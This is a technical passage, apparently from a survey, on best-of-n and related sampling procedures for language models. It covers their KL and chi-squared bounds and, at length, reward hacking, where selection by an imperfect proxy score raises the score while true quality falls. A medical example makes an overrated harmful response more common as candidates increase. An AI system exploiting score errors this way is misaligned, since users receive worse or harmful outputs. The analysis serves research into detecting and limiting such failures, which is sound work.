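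Whether the difference matters for language models depends on how probable individual responses are. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) argue in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that it is small because a model can produce so many responses, each with a low probability. Beirami and colleagues support this view by proving that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 16 candidates and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

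But some prompts have only a few likely answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B IT on hand-picked prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", and found that the formula was loose on such prompts even at about 20 candidates. The true KL stops growing once the procedure nearly always selects the highest-scoring response, but the formula keeps growing with n. For large n, the error is therefore at least about ln(n × the probability of that response under the base model). In the medical example, the true KL levels off at ln 100, or 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

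The formula is a safe limit on drift because it overestimates KL divergence. The error matters more when comparing methods, since published plots of score against KL make best-of-n look worse than it is.

### An estimator based on the returned response

Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses only n and ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

estimate = (1 − ε)ⁿ × (ln n + (n − 1) × ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × ln((1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε)

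This is the KL divergence of a system whose highest-scoring response has probability ε and whose other responses are each extremely unlikely. The second term covers cases where that response appears among the candidates, and the first covers the rest. The operator averages the estimate over many runs.

For the four responses, the results are as follows.

| n | Exact KL | Average estimate | Formula |
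|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 2.88 | 3.62 |

The estimate never exceeds the formula, but a single value can be far off. At n = 100, it is 3.59 if the system returns D and 1.66 if it returns C. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is always at least the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have no proof, so an operator who needs a guarantee should still use the formula.

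### Win rate for a given KL divergence

The win rate is the probability that a system's output scores higher than a fresh draw from the reference, with a tie counting as half a win. The reference has a win rate of 0.5 against itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1). The comparison involves n + 1 independent draws, and without ties each is equally likely to be the best, so the reference draw wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate. For the four responses at n = 4, it is 0.77 instead of 0.80, and in the example with two outputs it never exceeds 0.75.

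Gui and colleagues ask which output distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Without ties, the win rate is the average quantile u of the returned output. Exponentially tilting by a score gives the highest mean score at any given KL, so the optimal distribution tilts by u. Best-of-n instead tilts by ln u. Near the top of the ranking, ln u is almost the same as u − 1, and subtracting a constant from every score does not change a tilted distribution, so the two procedures perform almost equally well.

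| n | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 |

The largest difference, at n = 2, is less than one percentage point. This is a strong result, but the win rate is based on the score used for selection. The harmful response D beats 99.5 percent of reference draws on that score, so returning it more often raises the win rate.

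The comparison also assumes that KL is the right measure of unwanted change. Gui and colleagues doubt this themselves, because response length in their experiments varied a lot in ways that the estimated KL did not reflect. They see an advantage in best-of-n because the operator never has to estimate KL or optimise against the estimate.

The main drawback of best-of-n is that it requires n draws for every answer, so Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution. Training only on the winning responses improved the model little. Their method also trains on the worst candidate from each set. On a dialogue task with n = 8, it achieved a much higher win rate than other training methods with similarly small changes in response length.

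Another way to save draws is to sample until an output reaches a minimum score, as in a quantilizer. If a fraction w of reference outputs reaches that minimum, the KL is ln(1/w). Beirami and colleagues call this method rewind-and-repeat and show that its win rate is 1 − w/2. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, its win rate is 0.920 instead of 0.941, but it needs only about 6.3 draws on average instead of 16, so it is the better choice when computation is the main constraint. Its KL is easy to estimate from the number of draws alone. If M is the number of draws in a run, the average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) over many runs is an unbiased estimate, where a run that stops at the first draw counts as 0.

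The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning output scores. Mroueh proves that if the reference scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean score rises by at most σ × √(2 × KL). For normally distributed scores at n = 16, this bound is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77.

### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n always returns the top-scoring candidate, while soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random. It applies softmax to their scores, so the probability of picking candidate i is proportional to exp(t × sᵢ), where sᵢ is the candidate's score and t is the strength. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) credit the method to Verdun and colleagues (2025) in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*.

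At t = 0, or with a single candidate, soft best-of-n gives the reference distribution. It becomes ordinary best-of-n as t grows with n fixed, and approaches the exponentially tilted distribution of strength t as n grows with t fixed. Its main purpose is to approximate this tilted distribution using only the candidates' scores. Sampling from the tilted distribution directly would require its normalising constant, which is an average over every response the model could give.

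The next table compares the procedures on the medical example, with t = 1 for the soft and tilted versions.

| | Reference | Soft best-of-4 | Tilted | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.259 | 0.171 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.335 | 0.279 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.377 | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| D (harmful) | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.039 |
| TV from the reference | 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

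By both measures, the tilted distribution is closer to the reference than best-of-4 is. But it returns the harmful response almost twice as often, because best-of-4 caps the likelihood ratio at 4, while D's ratio under tilting is 6.9.

### How fast soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution

The original paper on soft best-of-n proves an upper bound on the remaining distance, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, restate as a lemma. Write r(y) for the likelihood ratio of the tilted distribution to the reference. The proof has three steps:

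1. The system returns y if one of the n candidates is y and wins against the other n − 1. Its probability is therefore n × ref(y) times the average of exp(t × s(y)) / (exp(t × s(y)) + the sum of the other candidates' exponentials).
2. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. Replacing the other candidates' exponentials by their mean therefore gives soft(y) ≥ tilted(y) / (1 + (r(y) − 1)/n).
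3. KL(tilted, soft) is the average of ln(tilted(y)/soft(y)) under the tilted distribution. It is at most the logarithm of the average of 1 + (r(y) − 1)/n. Under the tilted distribution, r(y) has an average of 1 + chi-squared.

The result is

KL(tilted, soft) ≤ ln(1 + chi-squared/n)

where chi-squared is the divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference. For the four responses it is 1.01, so the bound is 0.225 nats at n = 4, while the actual KL is 0.055. With 100 candidates the bound is 0.010.

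Long responses can require far more candidates. Suppose the score is a sum over 50 independent parts, each equally likely to score 0 or 1. At t = 1, chi-squared is 0.21 for one part but about 16,000 for the whole response, because 1 + chi-squared multiplies across parts. The operator would need about 1.6 million candidates to reduce the bound to 0.01 nats. Selecting each part separately would require far fewer, but the scoring program would have to score every part as the model writes it.

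### An incorrect lower bound

The original paper also claims that the TV between soft best-of-n and the tilted distribution is at least a constant divided by √(n − 1), but this is false for two equally likely outputs with scores 0 and 1 at t = 1. If the bound held, an operator would need 100 times as many candidates to reduce the distance tenfold.

| n | TV | √n × TV | n × TV | KL(tilted, soft) |
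|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.163 | 0.231 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.212 | 0.0066 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.0015 |

The fourth column levels off while the third keeps falling, so for large n, TV falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n and is about 0.18/n. In any one set of candidates, the share of high-scoring outputs differs from one half by an amount of order 1/√n. These deviations are as often positive as negative, so their first-order effects cancel when we average over all possible sets. This leaves the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which is of order 1/n.

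The second step of the proof above also rules out the claimed rate in general. For outputs with r(y) above 1, it implies that tilted(y) − soft(y) is at most tilted(y) × (r(y) − 1)/n. Adding these up gives

TV(tilted, soft) ≤ (chi-squared + TV(tilted, ref)) / n

so TV falls at least as fast as 1/n whenever chi-squared is finite.

The paper's proof mistakenly replaces a term slightly above 1 with one below 1. This leads to the conclusion that every output is less probable under soft best-of-n than under the tilted distribution, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

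The paper also claims that its 1/n rate for KL is the best possible, and offers a two-output example as evidence. The calculation in that example drops a variance term of order 1/n. In the table, KL falls to about a quarter with each doubling of n, which suggests a rate of 1/n². The upper bound on KL is still correct, but soft best-of-n approaches its target faster than the paper says.

### Distance from the reference

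Phan and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidates, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference is never larger than that of the tilted distribution. The result does not require the scores to have a maximum.

They also give an upper bound that the operator can estimate without knowing any response's probability. If λᵢ is the probability that the program picks candidate i, the operator computes the sum of λᵢ × ln(n × λᵢ) and averages it over many sets of candidates. The sum is 0 if all candidates have the same chance and ln n if one is certain to win. Phan and colleagues prove that its average exceeds the KL of the tilted distribution by less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the maximum excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

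Aminian and colleagues have an older bound that uses only n, t and the score range M:

KL(soft, ref) ≤ ln(n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−t × M)))

For the example with two outputs and n = 2, this gives 0.380 nats. Phan and colleagues' average is 0.055, and the actual KL is 0.027. The older bound is loose because it does not depend on which outputs have high scores. In a test by Phan and colleagues with eight possible outputs, the KL was small when common outputs had the high scores and much larger when rare ones did, but the older bound was the same in both cases.

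The older bound is useful for rare harms because the expression inside its logarithm also caps the maximum likelihood ratio, which is not obvious from the bound's KL form. The cap holds because each of the n candidates wins with probability at most 1/(1 + (n − 1) × exp(−t × M)), and multiplying this by n gives the expression. In the medical example with n = 4 and t = 1, no response can become more than 3.48 times as probable as it is under the reference. The probability of D is therefore at most 3.5 percent, and its actual value is 2.9 percent. The operator can calculate this limit knowing only the score range and the probability of harm under the reference.

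## Selecting outputs by an imperfect score

The score in a selection procedure is usually a proxy score, a number that a program can compute to approximate the quality the operator wants. Its error is the score minus the true quality. Developers usually fit a reward model to typical responses, so its errors tend to be small on average under the reference distribution. The errors may be much larger on responses that the reference system rarely produces, and selection can make those responses common.

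Selection also favours overestimates. If several candidates have the same true quality, the program returns the one whose score overestimates it the most. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the true qualities of the four medical responses are 0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and −7 for D. The score is correct for the first three and 10 points too high for D, the harmful response. Best-of-n sampling gives the following results.

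| Candidates | Mean score | Mean true quality | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.20 | 0.049 |
| 16 | 2.12 | 0.63 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 2.63 | −3.71 | 0.634 |

As the number of candidates grows, the mean score keeps rising, but the true quality peaks at five candidates. From 17 candidates onwards, it is lower than with no selection. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a system gets a higher score by exploiting the score's errors while the true quality falls.

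### A limit on the error after selection

The Cauchy-Schwarz argument that limits the change in expected loss also works with the error in place of the loss:

mean error after selection ≤ mean error under the reference + √(chi-squared × variance of the error under the reference)

In the medical example, the error has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.99 under the reference. The tilted distribution at t = 1 has a chi-squared divergence of 1.01 from the reference, so its mean error is at most 0.10 + √(1.01 × 0.99) = 1.10. The actual value is 0.69. Since the mean score is 1.45, the operator can conclude that the mean true quality is at least 0.35. The actual mean quality is 0.76, which is better than the reference value of 0.61, but the bound is too loose to prove the improvement.

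Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit that can show an improvement. It uses the correlation r between the score and the true quality under the reference, which must be positive. Measure both quantities in standard deviations from their reference means. The argument then has three steps:

1. The score equals r times the quality plus a remainder. Under the reference, the remainder has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
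2. Selection can raise the mean of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared).
3. Any further gain in the score must come from a gain in quality.

Therefore

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

In the example, r is 0.478. Tilting raises the mean score by 0.917 standard deviations, and the square root is 0.882. The quality must therefore rise by at least 0.074 standard deviations, or 0.08 points. The actual gain is 0.15.

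Both limits depend on knowing how the score's errors behave under the reference, including the rare large ones. If an operator checks 200 reference responses, there is a 13 percent chance that none of them is D. The score would then appear to have a correlation of 1 and no errors.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL divergence controls the mean error only if large errors are rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference, some distributions have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes from errors, the true quality of such a distribution may be no better than the reference's.

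The proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a cutoff t to a constant divided by t. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, together they add at least that constant to the mean, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly their new total probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

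For example, suppose the error always exceeds 1, and exceeds any larger value x with probability 1/x³. It then has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. Increasing the probability of errors above t to 10/t gives the following results.

| Cutoff t | New probability of an error above t | Mean error | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100 thousand |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 16.5 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
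| 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 16.5 | 0.000034 | 1 billion |

The mean error is 11 times its reference value in every row. KL and TV shrink towards zero, but chi-squared grows. Keeping chi-squared at or below 0.01 would have limited the increase in the mean error to 0.09.

Chi-squared gives this protection only when the error has finite variance. If the error exceeded x with probability 1/x^1.5, the same construction would make chi-squared vanish too. A cap on the likelihood ratio would still work, because the mean of any nonnegative error could grow by at most a factor equal to the cap.

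If the errors are light-tailed, limiting KL also limits the mean error, and the possible increase in mean error shrinks to zero as KL does. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They prove similar results for drawing at random from all outputs above a minimum score, as a quantilizer does. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, as the minimum rises, mean quality returns to its reference value if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but grows if they are sufficiently light-tailed.

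Independence is a demanding assumption. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has random normal errors with a variance of 4 only when the quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but an extremely high score almost always comes from a mediocre output with a large error. The mean quality therefore approaches 1 as selection gets harder. (The paper gives 0, but outputs near the upper end of the range need a smaller error to reach the cutoff.)

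It is unclear how often heavy tails occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the best one 1 percent of the time would have required a large KL divergence, about 13.4 nats, to raise the mean score by less than 0.03. However, they could not search all possible sequences, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly rule out heavy-tailed errors.

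Even with heavy tails, training may not find the harmful low-KL distributions. Developers can prevent this failure by clipping the score to keep it bounded, but clipping creates a new error if extreme values matter. A stock-trading system with clipped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a moderately large one.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the value of the control parameter beyond which true quality falls while the score and the KL divergence keep rising. In the medical example, the threshold for best-of-n is five candidates.

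Their main theorem states that mean true quality either moves in one direction as the parameter rises or has exactly one turning point. It assumes two things about the procedure:

- A higher parameter always shifts probability towards higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of a higher-scoring output's probability to a lower-scoring one's increases.
- The derivative of an output's log probability with respect to the parameter is continuous and increases with the score. For best-of-n, this derivative is 1/n + ln u, where u is the score's quantile.

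Quality can then follow one of four patterns: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise (which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking").

The theorem applies this claim to every bounded, nonnegative measure of true quality, which is too general. If the qualities of A, B, C and D were 0, 1, 0 and 1, mean quality under best-of-n would rise from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.42 with three, fall to 0.18 with 15, and then rise towards 1. Mean quality would therefore have two turning points, even though best-of-n meets both conditions.

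The result does hold for best-of-n if true quality itself has at most one turning point as the score increases. A short argument shows why for the usual case, in which quality first rises with the score and then drops:

1. Going from n to n + 1 candidates changes the mean quality by a sum over the steps in quality. A step at quantile u contributes its size times uⁿ × (1 − u). In the main example, the steps are +1 at 0.50, +1 at 0.80 and −9 at 0.99.
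2. With each further candidate, the contribution of a step shrinks by the factor u.
3. The rises are at lower quantiles than the drops, so their contributions shrink faster. Once the drops outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger n.

When the number of candidates increases from four to five, the two rises add 0.113 to quality and the drop subtracts 0.086. From five to six, the rises add 0.081 and the drop subtracts 0.086, so quality begins to fall.

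The best achievable quality also depends on the procedure. In this example, mean quality peaks at about 0.80 with exponential tilting, 1.20 with best-of-n and 1.55 with a quantilizer (at q = 0.20). Tilting does worst here because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring response most sharply, and that response is the overrated one.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-n requires a whole number of candidates, and going from one candidate to two already gives a TV of up to 0.25. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. The operator can set μ to any positive value, so the average number of candidates, μ + 1, doesn't have to be a whole number.

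Averaging the best-of-n density over the random number of candidates gives the density of the winner's quantile:

(μu + 1) × exp(μ × (u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson makes no output more than μ + 1 times as probable, a limit reached at the top of the ranking. The exponential factor makes the distribution close to an exponential tilt by the quantile u, which has the highest mean quantile at any given KL divergence. In numerical calculations by Khalaf and colleagues, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal tilt with the same mean quantile.

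Best-of-n is already close to the same optimum, so the main practical gain from best-of-Poisson is the finer control. Being close to the optimum also does not protect against errors in the score. In the medical example, the true quality of best-of-Poisson peaks at 1.14 with slightly fewer than six candidates on average, compared with 1.20 for best-of-five.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the hacking threshold. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, but not the model's probabilities. The true scores could come from a stronger judge model that is too expensive to run on every candidate. The algorithm works in three steps:

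1. It converts each proxy score into its quantile within the sample.
2. It uses the true scores to estimate how fast the mean quality changes with the control parameter. For best-of-n, this is the average of quality × (1/n + ln u) under the best-of-n distribution.
3. It finds the parameter value at which this rate is zero, and rounds it to a whole number for best-of-n.

In soft best-of-n, the operator fixes the number of candidates and tunes the selection strength. The optimal strength is the one at which quality and score are no longer correlated among the candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of selection.

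In a synthetic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to generate 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. They set the true score equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where the true score fell as the proxy score rose. Even when the scores differed only for the top 5 percent of responses, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true score about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n when choosing from roughly 50 or more candidates.

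In a second experiment, the reward model AlpacaRM supplied the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and four random seeds. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where reward hacking occurred, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak true score without the later decline. In some cases the proxy conflicted with the true score from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

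These experiments show that tuning works when the true scores are available and the sample is large. AlpacaRM is a reward model, though, so the experiments don't show how well the threshold transfers to human judgements. Rare harms also make tuning difficult. If no D appears among the medical system's scored responses, quality seems to rise with every additional candidate, and the algorithm finds no threshold.

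### KL and chi-squared in training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on proxy rewards in five environments to test which measure of distributional shift to limit. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards average vehicle speed, while the true aim is to keep total commuting time short. Without a penalty for departing from a base policy, the agents learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could move faster.

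The researchers compared KL with chi-squared, and also varied which distributions the penalty compares. A penalty on action distributions compares what two policies do in the same situation, while a penalty on state-action distributions also compares how often they end up in each situation. In the glucose task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has similar action distributions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

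The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher values are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
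| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, the choice of distribution mattered far more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on actions alone did not improve on the base policy, but the chi-squared and KL penalties on states and actions together both did. Chi-squared beat KL in all four environments when the penalty covered both states and actions, but results were mixed when it covered only actions. When the penalty covered only states, a case the table leaves out, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

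A chatbot that gives a single response has only one state, the prompt, so the two kinds of distribution are the same. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL there, by 0.13 points, but the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27. Theory therefore supports chi-squared in chatbot training more strongly than this experiment does. The researchers also used the true reward to find the best penalty strength, which an operator with only a proxy could not do.

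### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close selection with an imperfect score can get to a better system that the operator would like to match. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score under the reference. The coverage coefficient C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the better system from the reference, so it is large when good responses are rare. For any selection method and any C of at least 16, up to the largest value the reference allows, there is a case in which the shortfall in true quality is at least

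¼ × ε × √C

More computation cannot remove this shortfall, because it comes from the score's errors.

For best-of-n, the upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. One falls roughly as C/n, as good responses become more likely to appear among the candidates. The other grows as ε × √n because the likelihood ratio is capped at n. No response becomes more than n times as probable, so the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of n.

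Balancing the two parts gives a shortfall proportional to about ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general. Cutting the score's error by a factor of eight therefore shrinks the bound on the shortfall only about fourfold, while the ideal bound would shrink eightfold. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal if the operator chooses n well and no response is much more probable under the better system than under the reference.

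Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, targets the distribution that maximises the mean score minus a chi-squared penalty of strength β. Each output's likelihood ratio is then (score − λ)/β, or zero if this is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the score, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially. When both penalties give the medical system a mean score of 1.45, the harmful response has a probability of 3.6 percent with chi-squared and 6.9 percent with KL.

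The sampler first estimates λ from a set of candidates. It then draws candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its target ratio. It needs roughly R/β draws, where R is the score range. Sampling from the KL-penalised distribution in the same way can take a number of draws exponential in R/β.

The method separates computation from the strength of selection. More candidates move the output closer to a fixed target rather than further from the reference, so performance has a guaranteed lower bound for any fixed β.

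Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models, allowing up to 8,192 candidates. When Phi-3-Mini answered GSM8K questions and OASST, a small open reward model, scored the answers, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the reference, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic method by 12.4 percent. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because they chose the best β for it but did not tune the number of candidates for best-of-n.

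### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the pessimistic sampler is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. Their method, caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the network predicts a new response's features badly, caution treats that response as unfamiliar and subtracts a penalty from its score. It then returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

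The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. The network's training data came only from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
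| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination nearly eliminated the decline, but it required a fairly strong penalty. In a separate test, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5 percent with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent with a weight of 0.8. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's never raised this accuracy above 74.9 percent.

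On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Part of the penalty's success may come from detecting whether a response follows the required answer format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was wrong and did not follow the format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

Caution doesn't reduce the distributional shift. It only changes the score used in best-of-n, so without ties, TV, KL, chi-squared and the maximum likelihood ratio stay the same for a given n. The improvement comes from moving probability towards different responses. A limit on the shift protects against errors the operator cannot identify, whereas caution works only if the worst errors are on responses that look unfamiliar.

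### Best-of-n for robot actions

The same problem arises when a robot chooses among possible movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) used 60 simulated tasks with safety constraints to test a model that turns camera images and instructions into actions. A verifier simulated each candidate action sequence for five control steps and scored its safety and progress. The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the verifier: noise in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, and one that responded too strongly.

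Averaged over the three errors, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent and lowered the rate of safety violations from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With an accurate verifier, the rates were 49.8 and 4.5 percent.

Performance on some groups of tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an arm model that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82 percent at 30 candidates to 70 percent at 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, but a rerun of these tasks with more repetitions showed a similar decline.

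Filtering out candidates that the verifier predicts to be unsafe does not prevent unsafe selections. With noisy object positions, a rule that accepted only candidates predicted to be safe selected an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. More candidates gave the verifier more chances to miss a violation.

Soft best-of-n helped modestly. At 75 candidates, the following strengths gave some of the best results for each error.

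| Verifier error | Strength | Safe completion, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

No single strength was best on both measures for every kind of error. The gains are uncertain because each rate comes from 600 episodes, with a margin of a few percentage points, and the researchers compared the strengths on the same episodes. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress helped in the hardest human-safety tasks, but it lowered safe completion from 54.2 to 48.8 percent across 57 tasks with an arm model that responded too weakly.

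### Scores that can be verified

If the score has no error on any output the system can return, the error term in the chi-squared limit is zero, so the size of the shift does not matter. If the score is sometimes too low but never too high, the mean true quality is still at least the mean score under any distribution.

For example, suppose a model writes a correct formal proof with probability 0.01 and a reliable proof checker examines every candidate. With 100 candidates, the probability of returning a correct proof is about 63 percent. All four measures, including TV and KL, would have the same values if a faulty score raised the probability of an equally rare harmful response by the same amount, so the operator has to know whether the score is reliable.

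The check must also cover everything that matters. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the user meant. In the robot experiments, violations still occurred in 4.5 percent of episodes with the accurate verifier, because it checked only five control steps ahead and allowed task progress to outweigh a predicted violation.

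## Accepting or rejecting samples by comparing models

Acceptance sampling compares the probabilities that different models assign to a candidate, whereas best-of-n and quantilizers choose outputs by a score. Speculative decoding uses acceptance sampling to save time, and consensus sampling uses it to limit the influence of unsafe models. In both, the overlap between the models' distributions determines how often the sampler accepts a candidate.

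### Speculative decoding

A large language model normally needs one full pass through its network for each token. Most of that time goes into moving data through memory, so scoring several tokens in one pass takes little longer than scoring one. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A small, fast draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model, called the target, scores all of them in a single pass. Write q(x) for the draft model's probability of token x and p(x) for the target's. The sampler then goes through the draft in order:

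1. It accepts token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
2. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token. Only tokens with p(x) above q(x) are eligible, with probabilities proportional to p(x) − q(x).
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the target.

The acceptance rate is exactly 1 − TV, a result that Kumar, Dao and May (2026), in *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, credit to Leviathan and colleagues (2023). The proof also shows that the output has no shift at all:

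1. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), so the sampler proposes and accepts x with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The sum over all tokens is the overlap, 1 − TV.
2. The sampler therefore rejects with probability TV. The positive differences p(x) − q(x) also add up to TV, so the replacement step returns x with probability TV × (p(x) − q(x))/TV = p(x) − q(x) if this is positive, and never otherwise.
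3. The smaller of p(x) and q(x), plus any amount by which p(x) exceeds q(x), is p(x).

Suppose each of the four medical responses is a single token. The target is the reference distribution, and the draft model is the tilted one, which returns the harmful response D more often.

| Response | Draft | Target | Chance of acceptance | Accepted drafts | Replacements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
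| A | 0.171 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.329 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.279 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.021 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.481 | 0.190 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 |
| D (harmful) | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 1.000 | | 0.650 | 0.350 | 1.000 |

No exact rule of this kind can accept more often. The draft token and the final token form a coupling of the two distributions, so they differ with probability at least TV. Whenever they differ, the sampler must have rejected the draft.

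The output distribution is the same as the target model's, so safety tests of the target remain valid no matter how unsafe the draft model is. *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Ribar and Balanca, 2026) concludes that the exact rule needs no new evaluation in theory, but suggests small checks for numerical deviations.

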